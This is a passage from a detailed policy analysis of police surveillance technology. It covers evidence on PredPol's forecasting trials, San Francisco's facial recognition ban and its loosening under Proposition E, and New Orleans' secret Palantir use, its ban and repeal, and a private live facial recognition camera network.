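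The software was clearly better at forecasting. On days when officers had the software's map, 4.2 percent of crimes happened inside its boxes, compared with 2.2 percent on days when they had the analysts' map. Patrols could have affected these figures, so in one division the researchers also scored maps that officers never saw. There, the software predicted 4.7 percent of crimes and the analyst 2.1 percent.

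In a similar test in two districts of Kent, England, the software predicted 1.4 and 1.7 times as many crimes as the analyst, a smaller advantage than the 2.2 times in Los Angeles. Kent's analyst spent three to four hours a day studying known offenders, including where they lived and worked, while the Los Angeles analysts mostly placed their boxes where crimes had recently occurred. The software may therefore help less when a police force already does careful analysis. Kent did not give officers the maps, so the test could not show whether using them would have reduced crime.

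The reported 7.4 percent fall in crime in Los Angeles is much less convincing than the accuracy results. Mohler and colleagues derived it by comparing each day's crime with the minutes officers spent in the boxes, not by comparing the software's days with the analysts' days. On the software's days, every extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, out of the 58 the model predicts with no patrols in the boxes. But officers have less time to visit boxes on busy days, so high crime may have caused low patrol time rather than the reverse.

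Because the maps were randomly assigned to days, the crime counts can be compared directly. The Foothill division used each kind of map for 62 days, and residents reported 346 crimes on the software's days and 347 on the analysts'. In the Southwest division, with 117 days of each, the totals were 981 and 986. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day with the software and 8.9 with the analysts. These differences are well within chance, but the trial was too small to settle the question. If the software's maps had cut crime by 4 percent more than the analysts' did, the difference would have been about 80 crimes, and the standard error of the comparison is about 63.

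Mohler and Brantingham had founded PredPol, and three of the other five authors sat on its advisory board, as the paper's acknowledgements disclose. The remaining two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. One of them, Sean Malinowski of the Los Angeles police, had his contact details in PredPol's sales literature, according to SF Weekly. A town that relied on this trial was therefore relying on people with an interest in the result, though that doesn't make the data wrong, and the random assignment was a strength. *Micro Places*, a summary from the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy for readers who want to know what works in policing, rates the trial "Very Rigorous" and the practice "Effective".

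### Trials and checks by outsiders

Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, ran an earlier independent trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) covers a different system, which updated its forecasts monthly. Police sent special units to the places it identified. The trial randomly assigned six police districts to use the forecasts or to carry on as before. The summary by NCJRS (2014), the US Justice Department's research library, reports no statistical evidence that crime fell more with the forecasts, and lists low statistical power among the likely reasons. With only six districts, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

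Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, tested HunchLab in 20 districts in 2015 and 2016. They assigned five districts to each of four groups. In the first group, officers heard about the forecast areas at the start of their shift. The second group also had a marked police car that patrolled only those areas, and the third had an unmarked car instead. The fourth group received no forecasts.

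Only the marked cars produced a meaningful reduction, with 31 percent less property crime than expected in and around the forecast squares. Telling officers about the forecasts, which is the cheapest way for a town to use such software, had no measurable effect alone. In the districts without forecasts, the equivalent areas averaged about 14 property crimes each in three months, so a 31 percent cut is about four crimes. The patrols took a dedicated car in each district for eight hours a day, although crime also fell in the eight hours after the car left. Ratcliffe and colleagues doubt that the effect was large enough to change property crime across a district. The trial also can't show whether the software helped, because no district sent a marked car to places that officers had picked themselves.

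Los Angeles's police inspector general reviewed the department's data-driven programmes, including PredPol, in March 2019. KQED reports that the inspector general could not determine whether the programmes worked and called for tougher standards on data collection and record keeping. The department had used PredPol for years by then and had taken part in its main trial. It dropped the software in 2020, citing its budget.

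The only detailed check of PredPol in a small place comes from Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. Plainfield paid $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 forecasts from February to December 2018 with the city's crime reports. A forecast counted as correct if police recorded the predicted type of crime in the predicted place during the predicted shift. Fewer than 100 forecasts, under half a percent, were correct. The success rate was 0.6 percent for robberies and aggravated assaults, and 0.1 percent for burglaries.

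Those figures sound worse than they are, because the software made about 80 forecasts a day in a city that recorded roughly one relevant crime a day. Even if each of the 336 relevant crimes had matched exactly one forecast, the success rate would have been only 1.4 percent. A fairer measure is the share of crimes the software predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10 percent. The Markup calls this slightly better than throwing darts at a map. The software probably did much better than chance on robberies and assaults. The boxes for those crimes covered roughly 2 percent of Plainfield's six or so square miles at any time, and they contained 14 percent of the robberies and assaults.

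Police departments don't assign patrols at random. Crime is so concentrated that half of Seattle's reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5 percent of its blocks, and most officers know where such blocks are. Showing that PredPol was worth buying would have required comparing it with a plain map of the previous year's crimes, which neither The Markup nor the Los Angeles trial did.

Officers in Plainfield visited only 129 of the forecast boxes, and officials said that even those visits were coincidences. Captain David Guarino told The Markup that he didn't believe the department had used the software "that often, if at all". The company's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant, Larry Brown, who described a robbery ten feet from a predicted spot and wrote, "I love our successes". Guarino didn't recognise the incident. With 80 forecasts a day, a few such hits are inevitable, and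 a town that read the testimonial would have learned nothing about the other 99.5 percent of the forecasts. No evidence shows that Plainfield's contract required the testimonial.

| Evaluation | What it compared | Main result | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohler and colleagues, Los Angeles | PredPol's maps and analysts' maps, on random days | Better forecasts; 7.4% less crime than estimated without patrols | PredPol's founders, advisers and two police officers |
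| Hunt and colleagues, Shreveport | Districts with and without another system | No detectable effect | RAND, with federal funding |
| Ratcliffe and colleagues, Philadelphia | Three ways of using HunchLab, and no forecasts | 31% less property crime with marked cars only | Academics and police staff |
| Los Angeles inspector general | The police department's own records | Could not tell whether PredPol worked | City oversight office |
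| The Markup, Plainfield | PredPol's forecasts and crime reports | Under 0.5% of forecasts correct; 10% of crimes caught | Journalists |

### How slowly the evidence travelled

Some customers quickly found that PredPol didn't suit them. In 2014, a year after the police in Milpitas, California, signed up, a lieutenant wrote that the software was "time consuming and impractical" and that he had found no evidence of a significant fall in crime. According to the laboratory argument, other towns will use results like this. But the evaluation was internal and did not appear on a company website, and a wider audience learned of it only when The Markup published it seven years later.

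Fresno, California, bought PredPol in 2016, two years after the Shreveport report. The contract was worth $80,000, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Fresno Police Department*. The city had already tried another supplier's forecasting tool and found it not very useful, according to a City of Fresno document. City staff preferred PredPol partly because it was easier to use and came with more applications, which are reasonable things to want in software but not evidence that the forecasts reduce crime.

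Oakland decided against the software without waiting for a trial. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* describes how Birch, a police official, withdrew his funding request because he feared the software would lead officers to stop even more Black and Hispanic people, though he accepted that it might reduce crime. More data on burglaries would not have changed his mind, so two cities can adopt different policies without either having overlooked the evidence.

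In Elgin, Illinois, officers complained that the software gave them information they already had. When the department raised this with the company, it replied that the software "may not be particularly effective in communities that have little crime", according to a 2019 master's thesis by police chief Ana Lalley. A warning like that would have been most useful to small towns before they signed. Elgin has about twice Plainfield's population, but the company was also selling to Niles, another Illinois suburb, which has about half Plainfield's population and received 231 forecasts a day.

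The public evidence came mostly from outsiders. The federal government funded RAND's trial. The Markup could study PredPol only because its reporters found millions of forecasts on an unsecured server linked from the Los Angeles police website. They asked 38 departments for records of when officers had visited the boxes, and only Plainfield supplied more than a few days' worth. Plainfield, the only department whose data allowed a check, had barely used the product, so nobody could test the company's claim that patrols in the boxes prevent crime. The results appeared in October 2023, nearly five years after the forecasts and less than three months before the company closed.

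Residents had even less chance to judge the software. Activists in at least six cities told The Markup they hadn't known their police used it. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, the chairman of the city's diversity task force said it never came up in meetings. PredPol's contracts and sales material are good evidence that the company deliberately tried to influence small governments, but the harm is harder to measure. Plainfield probably lost only the $36,000 it paid. Guarino said the money could have gone to the department's summer mentoring programme for children, which is some evidence of what an informed town would have preferred.

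### What replaced PredPol

Many customers had already left. Of the 38 departments in The Markup's 2021 investigation, only 15 were still paying, and two of those no longer used the software. When Geolitica closed, SoundThinking, a company best known for the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and took over its customers. SoundThinking also bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property, but told The Markup that the purchase did not include the code for forecasting crime. Former PredPol customers moved to Resource Router, SoundThinking's patrol management software. SoundThinking had bought HunchLab, a former PredPol competitor, in 2018, so both products ended up with the same owner.

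EFF reported in early 2021 that New Orleans and then Oakland had followed Santa Cruz in banning predictive policing. Oakland's police had already decided not to buy it, and Santa Cruz's had stopped using it, so in those two cities the ban mainly restricted future police chiefs.

Such bans may be harder to apply now that vendors sell forecasting as one feature of a larger product. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies the technology, predicted in 2021 that big suppliers of police data systems would keep offering forecasts but stop calling them predictive policing. Geolitica was already moving that way. In 2022 it offered the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and only the most expensive included automated daily guidance on where to patrol. The police chose the cheapest, which let them map where officers had been and pick their own patrol areas. To enforce a ban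 on forecasting, a council would have to know which level its police had bought.

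## San Francisco's facial recognition ban

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. The ban is still in the city's code, but officers have asked other agencies to run searches for them. In March 2024 voters approved a measure that loosened the surveillance rules around the ban, after a campaign funded largely by wealthy residents.

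### A ban on software the police weren't using

Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, proposed the ordinance in January 2019. *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) traces the ordinance to the false arrest of Denise Green. A licence plate reader had mistaken her Lexus for a stolen car, and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint. The city paid $500,000 to settle the lawsuits. The mistake did not involve facial recognition, but it led officials to look at surveillance tools more generally.

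As with many of the state laws that Tyler and Gerken studied, outsiders drafted much of the ordinance. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), helped write it, and The Voice of San Francisco names Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission, as its author. The police union opposed the ordinance. According to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police rally opposition to proposed law*, the union emailed supporters a draft letter to send to the supervisors, and Peskin received many identical copies.

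San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 for the ban on May 14, with two members absent, My TechDecisions reports. The board passed an amended version 10 to 1 on June 4. Mayor London Breed let it become law without her signature.

San Francisco's police had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco*, so the ban took little away from them. As in Santa Cruz, it mostly restricted what future chiefs could do. Because the testing had ended before the ban, nobody could measure the ban's effect on crime by comparing the years before and after it.

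Critics often object that the software misidentifies people of colour, but Hofer told Mehrotra his biggest worry was that it would "get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance". A trial could not have settled the argument, because evidence of better accuracy would answer the first objection but strengthen the second. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, thought the city should have regulated the technology instead of banning it.

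### What the ordinance covered

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' ordinance *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) made it unlawful for a city department to obtain, keep, access or use facial recognition or any information from it. A department that received such information by accident complied only if it had not requested the information and disclosed the receipt in an annual report. The original text therefore plainly covered asking a neighbouring police force to run a search.

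The district attorney and the sheriff could exempt a particular technology from the ban by certifying in writing that they needed it for an investigation or prosecution. The ban also did not apply to federally regulated facilities at the airport and port. Companies and residents could still use facial recognition and share their recordings with the police.

The ban was one subsection of a much longer surveillance ordinance. The board had to approve a policy for each surveillance tool, even one a department borrowed or got for free, so on paper the ordinance ruled out unapproved trials and gifts. The department also had to report other governments' experience with the tool, including failures and unexpected costs. Each year afterwards, it had to publish information, including crime statistics, to help the board judge whether the tool had worked.

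The laboratory argument depends on those reports, because they require a city to look up other places' results and publish its own. But the city's auditors later found that dozens of older tools had gone years without an approved policy.

The board dropped a clause that would have made knowing violations a crime. The ordinance left enforcement largely to residents, who could sue the city if it did not correct a violation within 30 days of being told about it. A resident who won could get a court order or declaration and recover legal fees, but not damages.

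The ban's literal wording also prevented the city from buying phones that unlock by recognising their owner's face. In December 2019 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 11 to 0 for an amendment, *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019). It allows devices with built-in facial recognition if a department needs them for something else, can't delete the feature and doesn't use it.

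The amendment also narrowed the wording of the ban to facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", and information obtained from it. A search on another police force's computer is arguably outside that wording. But the amended text still protects a department that accidentally receives facial recognition information only if the department did not request it. That condition would make little sense if departments were free to ask.

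### The cities that followed

Other cities began to follow San Francisco before its ban had produced any results to learn from. In June 2019, a month before the ban took effect, MuckRock's *With federal facial recognition regulation stalled, local legislators start to step in* described officials from California to Massachusetts preparing their own rules. Oakland, Berkeley and Alameda were among the cities that soon passed bans, perhaps because their councils shared San Francisco's objections or wanted to join a movement.

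48 Hills' *SF's private surveillance state* says that nearly two dozen municipalities followed San Francisco, so about two dozen is the best available figure for how many places passed a ban. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 of them. A reliable count of the local bans in force in 2026 is hard to find. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* reported in 2022 that rising crime and lobbying by developers threatened the bans, and that New Orleans and the state of Virginia were among the places backing away from them.

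It is less clear how much of San Francisco's text the other cities copied. The ACLU was promoting a model surveillance ordinance. Secure Justice, a non-profit that Hofer directs, says in the Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues SFPD for Violating Facial Recognition Ban* that it "strongly advocated" for such laws. Six other Northern California municipalities had already tightened their surveillance rules when San Francisco acted. The cities' laws therefore probably share some wording, but it may have come from the campaigners rather than San Francisco.

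### Searches by other agencies

In May 2024 The Washington Post reported that San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies to run at least five facial recognition searches since the ban took effect. Police in neighbouring Daly City ran some of them and a regional intelligence centre ran others, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. None of the searches succeeded. Police in Austin, Texas, which also had a ban, had made 13 such requests to a neighbouring department.

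The recorded numbers don't support the suggestion in SFist's *Report SFPD Skirting SF's Facial Recognition Ban by Just Farming Requests Out* (2024) that the ban "may have been a sham". Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reported that the police admitted to getting around the ban six times and blamed most of the violations on two officers. That is little more than one search a year in a large city, so if the list is complete, the ban stopped almost all use. But the Post's figure came from the department's own summary to the supervisors, and the city's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, said that police were using the technology without disclosing it.

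Secure Justice sued the city in 2024. The organization says it obtained documents about the outside searches in 2021 and notified the city, which did not correct the problem. The suit also accuses the police of failing to give required notice 42 times, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025). In 2026 Hofer said the case was ongoing.

In an earlier suit under the ordinance, filed in 2020, EFF and the ACLU accused the police of using a business district's cameras to watch the George Floyd protests. They lost in the trial court and on appeal.

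In September 2025 Supervisor Matt Dorsey, a former police spokesman, and two colleagues introduced a bill to stop courts from awarding legal fees to people who win such cases. Dorsey said the fees encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits" and let the advocates who wrote the law profit from it. EFF replied that officials responsible for enforcing the law against other officials rarely have the resources. Since the ordinance offers no damages, a resident who won without a fee award would have paid a lawyer and received only an order for the city to comply.

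### Proposition E

Elected officials' support for the surveillance rules weakened well before the 2024 vote. In 2022 Breed proposed loosening the ordinance, then withdrew the plan after two months of public opposition, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *The Fight Against Surveillance in San Francisco*. That September the supervisors voted 7 to 4 to let police watch live video from private cameras in a 15-month trial, 48 Hills (2022) reported.

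Breed then put a broader measure, Proposition E, on the ballot for March 5, 2024. *Proposition E* (San Francisco Department of Elections, 2024) reverses the default for new police technology. Under the 2019 ordinance, police had to wait for the board to approve a policy before using a new tool. Now they can start using it immediately, have a year to submit a policy, and can continue after that unless the board passes an ordinance rejecting the policy.

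For example, the police began a pilot of GPS trackers, which officers fire at vehicles, in October 2024. The supervisors approved a policy for the trackers in April 2026, by 9 votes to 1. A city committee had held a public hearing and recommended the policy before the pilot began, so the trackers were not secret. The ordinance, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Police Surveillance Technology Policy for Electronic Location Tracking Devices* (2026), finds that the benefits outweigh the costs but cites no results from the pilot, though a trial could have informed the board's decision.

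Proposition E also lets the police chief decide where to put public safety cameras, after a community meeting. Previously, the Police Commission, a civilian oversight body, had to find that a location had substantial crime and that the affected community significantly supported the camera. The measure exempts these cameras and police drones from the surveillance ordinance. It keeps some limits, including a 30-day limit on storing public footage unless a captain or more senior officer decides an investigation needs it longer.

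Other parts of Proposition E let police chase more fleeing cars and file fewer written reports on their use of force. Voters had to accept or reject the measure as a whole. It passed with 54.1 percent of the vote, 120,529 to 102,288, according to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E, Limit Police Department Administrative Task Time*.

### Who paid for the campaign

The biggest early donor was Chris Larsen, a founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, who gave $250,000 in December 2023. Mission Local (2024) lists the other large gifts. Ron Conway, a technology investor, gave $100,000, and Emmett Shear, a founder of the video streaming company Twitch, gave $49,000. The police union reportedly gave $50,000. By late January supporters had raised roughly $650,000, and a further $250,000 from Ari Lurie brought the total to about $900,000. The ACLU's Northern California branch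 had put $100,000 into the opposing campaign. On these figures, which were not final, supporters had about nine times as much money as opponents.

48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* reports that Larsen also donated to the police department's $10 million Real Time Information Center, which coordinates plate readers and drones. It quotes Hofer as saying that Larsen's offices house the centre. Like gifts from police foundations, such donations can let a donor's priorities shape what equipment the police have, even if the city would have spent the money differently.

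Proposition E made such gifts easier to accept. The 2019 ordinance required the board to approve a policy before a department took a private donation for surveillance technology. The police can now acquire the technology first and submit the policy within a year, and the ordinance doesn't require a policy for drones. The 2019 text retained a separate rule that the board must approve grants of $100,000 or more, but that vote doesn't decide how police may use the equipment.

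### Bought or persuaded

Some critics think the donations explain the result. 48 Hills' *Here come the billionaires* (2023) called Larsen and Conway "oligarchs" and said their money would undermine police accountability. The measure would have failed if about 9,100 people had voted no instead of yes, a margin small enough for money to have mattered. In Bardhan and Mookherjee's model, campaign money influences voters who know little about a policy, and many San Franciscans may not have known that a measure about car chases and paperwork also changed who approves surveillance tools.

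Recorded crime does not explain the vote well either. The San Francisco Mayor's Office (2024) said after the vote that crime rates in 2023 had been the lowest in a decade. Voters might still have been worried because of what they saw and heard, but the campaign may have added to those worries.

Other facts suggest voters knew what they wanted. Breed was at risk of losing her job, and public safety already dominated the mayoral race, according to *San Francisco Voters Pass Measure to Expand Police Powers* (2024). Daniel Lurie, a challenger who later became mayor, supported the measure too, so both candidates apparently thought it would be popular. The supervisors voted on live video more than a year before Larsen's donation. Opponents also warned the public about the surveillance provisions, and voters could read in KQED's *Proposition E* that the measure would allow cameras and drones with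 facial recognition.

On the same day that voters approved Proposition E, they rejected Proposition B, which would have set minimum police staffing levels but depended on a new or amended tax. KTVU's *San Francisco propositions* reported that about 67 percent had voted no in an early count. Voters may have liked Proposition E partly because it seemed to offer more policing without a tax.

Larsen's record doesn't fit the usual pattern of vendor capture. He made his money in cryptocurrency, and Mission Local's *Tech execs funnel 273K to DA Brooke Jenkins state committee* (2024) calls cameras his "pet project". He thought the city had overcorrected against the police after George Floyd's murder, but he had also donated heavily against the recall of Boudin, a district attorney whom many police supporters disliked. He seems to have been paying for policies he believed in, though his influence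 was still unequal because a resident without $250,000 can't do the same.

The evidence better supports the changed-minds reading, though the money could have decided the vote. Donors gave openly to a mayor's proposal that already matched the board's direction, and residents voted on it. That falls short of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. But the result does not show that most residents wanted weaker surveillance rules, because they could not vote on those rules separately.

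Some later weakening of the rules did not depend on donors or worried voters. In July 2026 the supervisors voted 7 to 4 to audit the city's surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. The change was part of a 362-page clean-up of the city's code, which the city attorney's office prepared with a Stanford lab that used AI to find redundant provisions. Mission Local (2026) reports that Supervisor Myrna Melgar, who voted no, relied on Anthropic's AI model Claude to understand the changes. Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected specifically to the less frequent audits, so the board knew about them, but it had to decide on them together with hundreds of pages of unrelated changes.

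### What remains of the ban

The ban remains in the San Francisco Administrative Code after Proposition E. City departments generally may not use facial recognition on their own software or devices. The law is much less clear for public cameras and drones, because Proposition E exempted them from the chapter that contains the ban. The ACLU warned before the vote that police could use "face-scanning drones", and said this was the City Attorney's view.

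The ban might still apply despite an exemption in the same chapter, because it applies "notwithstanding" the rest of that chapter. This argument is weaker for drones, because Proposition E also created a new chapter that exempts them and overrides conflicting ordinances. For cameras, the measure exempts an "installation" that the police chief has approved, which might not include facial recognition software that police add later.

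Until the end of 2026, the supervisors need eight of their eleven votes to change the new chapter. From January 1, 2027, six will be enough, so a simple majority could state clearly that the ban applies to police drones.

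## New Orleans: secret use, a ban, a reversal and a private camera network

New Orleans police were still using facial recognition when the city council banned it in December 2020, unlike police in San Francisco, who had given it up before their city's ban. Officials in New Orleans had denied for years that the police used it. The council lifted the ban 19 months later, during a surge in murders, and then required the police to report every search. Few American cities have published such detailed figures on how facial recognition performs in police work. But the figures left out a private camera network that was sending live matches to officers' phones.

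### Palantir's free software

In February 2012 Mayor Mitch Landrieu signed an agreement that gave New Orleans free use of software from Palantir, a data analysis company with early funding from the CIA's venture capital arm. The council never voted on it. New Orleans has a "strong mayor" government, in which the council has no power to approve police contracts or policies. Palantir also donated the software through Landrieu's anti-violence programme, NOLA For Life, so it never went through public procurement or appeared in the council's budget.

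Residents found out six years later, when The Verge and Type Investigations published an investigation by the reporter Ali Winston (2018). The council's president, Jason Williams, and the head of its criminal justice committee, Susan Guidry, told Winston they had never heard of the arrangement. Defence lawyers hadn't heard of it either. In one gang member's trial, the government handed over more than 60,000 pages of evidence, none of which mentioned Palantir, according to a source familiar with the case.

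The software linked records from separate police databases, such as gang files, recordings of jail phone calls, and the cards officers filled in when they questioned people, including those they did not arrest. It also drew on social media posts. An analyst could enter a shooting victim's nickname or phone number and see who was connected to that person. The police used these connections to draw up a list of about 3,900 people they thought most likely to shoot someone or be shot. They summoned some people on the list to meetings that offered job training and health services, and warned them that prosecutors would be harsh if they offended again. "We know who you are. We know who your friends are," Landrieu said after the first meeting.

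Jeff Asher, the police analyst who ran this work, told a Palantir conference in 2014 that it could identify 30 to 40 percent of shooting victims. The list covered about one percent of residents, so this would be an impressive forecast if the shootings happened after the police drew up the list. It would not show that the meetings prevented any shootings. James Carville, a Democratic political strategist, said on the radio that murders had fallen by about a third since the project began, but he had no comparison group. The use of Palantir's software was secret even from two University of Cincinnati professors who had evaluated the city's anti-violence strategy, so they could not test what the software added. They had also helped design a gang database without knowing that it fed the software.

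This episode comes closer to capture by a vendor than any other in New Orleans. Carville, a paid adviser to Palantir, told Winston that the project was "entirely my idea" and that he had flown in with the company's chief executive to meet the mayor. Palantir got free access to city data to train its forecasting software, and used its New Orleans work to market its services to another police agency for a multimillion-dollar contract.

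It is less certain what informed residents would have chosen. Two weeks after the story appeared, Landrieu's press office said the city would not renew the agreement, which suggests that he did not want to defend it in public. But the agreement was already due to expire that February. Williams said he wasn't necessarily against using data in this way, and that his view would depend on whether the police had used the list to protect people or to target them.

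### Denials, then a ban

In late 2017 the city began installing its own police cameras under a $40 million public safety plan. Officials promised not to use facial recognition with them, and the city's website carried the promise in bold type. *Neighborhoods Watched* (2021), by the local non-profit newsroom The Lens, describes how the city failed to keep that promise. In November 2020 the police admitted to The Lens that detectives had been using facial recognition since at least 2018. They had sent their pictures to a state intelligence centre, which ran the searches. The department defended its earlier denials by arguing that the city did not own the software.

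Even the police chief seems not to have known. "I had no idea we even had access to this," Superintendent Shaun Ferguson told the council. Earlier that November, the city had told the ACLU of Louisiana, in response to a records request, that the police did not employ facial recognition software. Emails it released later showed that detectives had a regular procedure for requesting searches. As with Clearview's free trials, employees had been using a tool without their chief's knowledge, but here another government supplied it, and there is no sign that a company had arranged this.

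Williams had been working on a surveillance ordinance with Eye on Surveillance, a coalition of local activists, for most of 2020, but the council had repeatedly delayed it. The council passed it 6 to 1 a month after the disclosure. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020) reports that the ordinance also banned cell-site simulators (stingrays) and software that tracks people by features such as their clothing. Ferguson and some council members had asked for more time so that the police could write a policy. Williams and another member, Helena Moreno, replied that the city should ban the technology until it had rules or the software became more reliable.

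The ordinance prevented officials from excusing their use of facial recognition by saying that someone else owned the software. It barred them from accessing the technology or using information derived from it, and allowed outside evidence only if no city official had requested it or known about it. But the council had removed most of Eye on Surveillance's original proposal, which would have required approval and regular reports for every part of the city's surveillance system. A proposed ban on licence plate readers was also dropped. The final ordinance banned four surveillance tools but created no reliable way to find out whether the city was using others.

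### The murder surge and the reversal

New Orleans had 145 murders in the first half of 2022, far more per person than any other American city, according to Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022). The city was on course for its highest total since the late 1990s, and its police force had shrunk. Mayor LaToya Cantrell and the police asked the council to lift the ban, as did the NOLA Coalition, a group of more than a hundred local businesses and organisations. Williams, who had helped to ban the technology and was now district attorney, told the council that it "could be an amazing tool".

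Nobody could show that the ban had made the city more dangerous. Murders were rising in most big American cities, with and without such bans. The police had used facial recognition for at least two years before the ban. Council members asked for data to support the department's request, but the department had not tracked how it used the software or whether it had helped, as Ng (2023) reported in Politico's *'Wholly Ineffective and Pretty Obviously Racist'*.

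On July 21, 2022, the council voted 4 to 2 to let police request facial recognition searches when they investigate violent crimes. Moreno, who opposed the change, was absent. The vote also lifted the ban on cell-site simulators.

The murder surge explains this decision better than capture by a vendor does. The state already had the facial recognition software, so no company stood to win a facial recognition contract from the city directly through the repeal. The business groups lobbied openly, alongside an elected mayor, and their members had an interest in less crime. They were also better organised than most residents, so Bardhan and Mookherjee's model would predict that they had more than their share of influence. Eye on Surveillance said the people of New Orleans had "resoundingly opposed" the repeal, but the city never held a public vote on it.

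Two weeks later the three opponents of the repeal won unanimous support for a set of safeguards. Their draft would have required an officer to get a judge's approval before each search. The criminal court's judges objected that nobody had explained how the technology worked or how the police would use it, so the council removed the requirement and instead invited the judges to join a working group. The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) quotes a resident, Jenny Fischman, who asked why the council had approved a technology that the judges didn't understand.

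The council kept the reporting requirement. For each search, the police had to record the officer and the supervisor who approved it, the crime, the grounds for suspicion, the suspect's race, any match, and the outcome of the investigation. Ng writes that no city had required this before. Detroit's police had already published the race of the people they searched for, but New Orleans's reports also gave the outcome of each case.

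### What the search reports showed

The reports for roughly the first year list 19 requests. Police cancelled two because they had already identified the suspect, and supervisors or the state centre turned down two others because the crimes did not qualify. Of the 15 searches that went ahead, six found a match and nine did not. Three of the six matches were wrong. The first arrest came in September 2023, eleven months after the first search.

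The wrong matches did not lead to false arrests, because detectives checked them. In one case they identified the real gunman by listening to jail phone calls. In another, they learned that the man the software had picked was nowhere near the murder. The New Orleans Police Department's draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, bars officers from arresting someone solely because of a match and a line-up identification.

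The case of Randal Reid, a Georgia man, shows why such checks matter. In 2022 the sheriff's office in neighbouring Jefferson Parish relied on a wrong match in a purse robbery, and Reid spent about a week in jail. Agaro (2025), in *Project Dystopia*, blames the New Orleans police for his arrest, but Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023) shows that it was the sheriff's case.

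Six matches from fifteen searches are too few to estimate accuracy precisely, and the true share of wrong matches could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent. The number of searches is much better evidence for judging the claim that helped win the vote, that the police needed facial recognition to deal with violent crime. Detectives ran about 15 searches in a year, in a city that had recorded 145 murders in six months. Even if every search had led to an arrest, the effect on violent crime would have been small.

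Detectives might have searched more often if the process had been quicker. A federal audit of the department's use in 2023, quoted in ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, found that only one of 19 requests had produced a match that helped investigators. Several investigators told the auditors they were reluctant to ask again because results took so long and matches were so unlikely. These figures come from a slow state service working with poor pictures, so a faster system with better cameras could produce more useful matches.

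Only one of the 15 searches was for a white suspect, and nearly all the others were for Black people. Councilman JP Morrell called the use of the system "pretty obviously racist". The department replied that race plays no part in deciding which images to submit. The reports don't show who is right, because New Orleans is a majority-Black city and nobody recorded the race of suspects in the cases where detectives could have requested a search but didn't.

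Asher, who had run the Palantir analysis for the police, reviewed the data as a consultant to the council and concluded that the technology might help in particular cases but was unlikely to change the trend in crime. Morrell confronted officials with the early results at a meeting in April 2023. Activists cited the reports as proof that they had been right. Ng obtained the reports through public records requests and publicized them nationally.

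The council's majority did not change its mind. Eugene Green, who had introduced the repeal, told Ng that if the system solved one crime in ten years without abuse, "that's a victory". By that standard, almost no result could count against the technology. Morrell did not propose a new ban because he lacked the votes. New Orleans had measured its policy and published disappointing results, as cities are supposed to do under the laboratory argument, but it did not change its rule.

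### A camera network the city doesn't run

While the council was reading about 19 requests, Project NOLA was using hundreds of cameras to search for faces without any request from a detective. Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded the non-profit in 2009. Home and business owners pay a fee to host a camera, starting at $20 a month for the simplest kind, and the video goes to Project NOLA's office on the University of New Orleans campus. The network grew from around 1,500 cameras in 2015 to more than 5,000 by 2025, according to Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* (2026).

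About 200 of the cameras, mostly in and around the French Quarter, can run live facial recognition. When the software found a likely match with someone on Project NOLA's list, it alerted police officers to the location through a phone app. Lagarde told Axios and NPR that live use began in 2022, but French (2025), in *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*, says it began in 2023. The difference matters legally because the city's ban was still in force for the first half of 2022.

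Accounts of the watch list also differ. In NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), Lagarde showed a reporter "hot lists" of about 250 people. The ACLU, summarising a Washington Post investigation, describes a watch list with tens of thousands of faces from police mugshot databases. Lagarde decides who goes on the list. Some are people police agencies want to find, and others are people he chose himself because he believes they are involved in serious crime.

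Lagarde told NPR that the system produces hundreds of hits on busy days. If the list has only 250 names, many of those hits must be mistakes or repeat sightings of the same people, and outsiders can't tell which. He plans to publish how many requests he gets from each agency, but that won't show how often an alert points to the wrong person. The council's reporting rules apply to the police, not to Project NOLA. Public records law, which Ng used to obtain the police reports, generally doesn't cover private organisations either.

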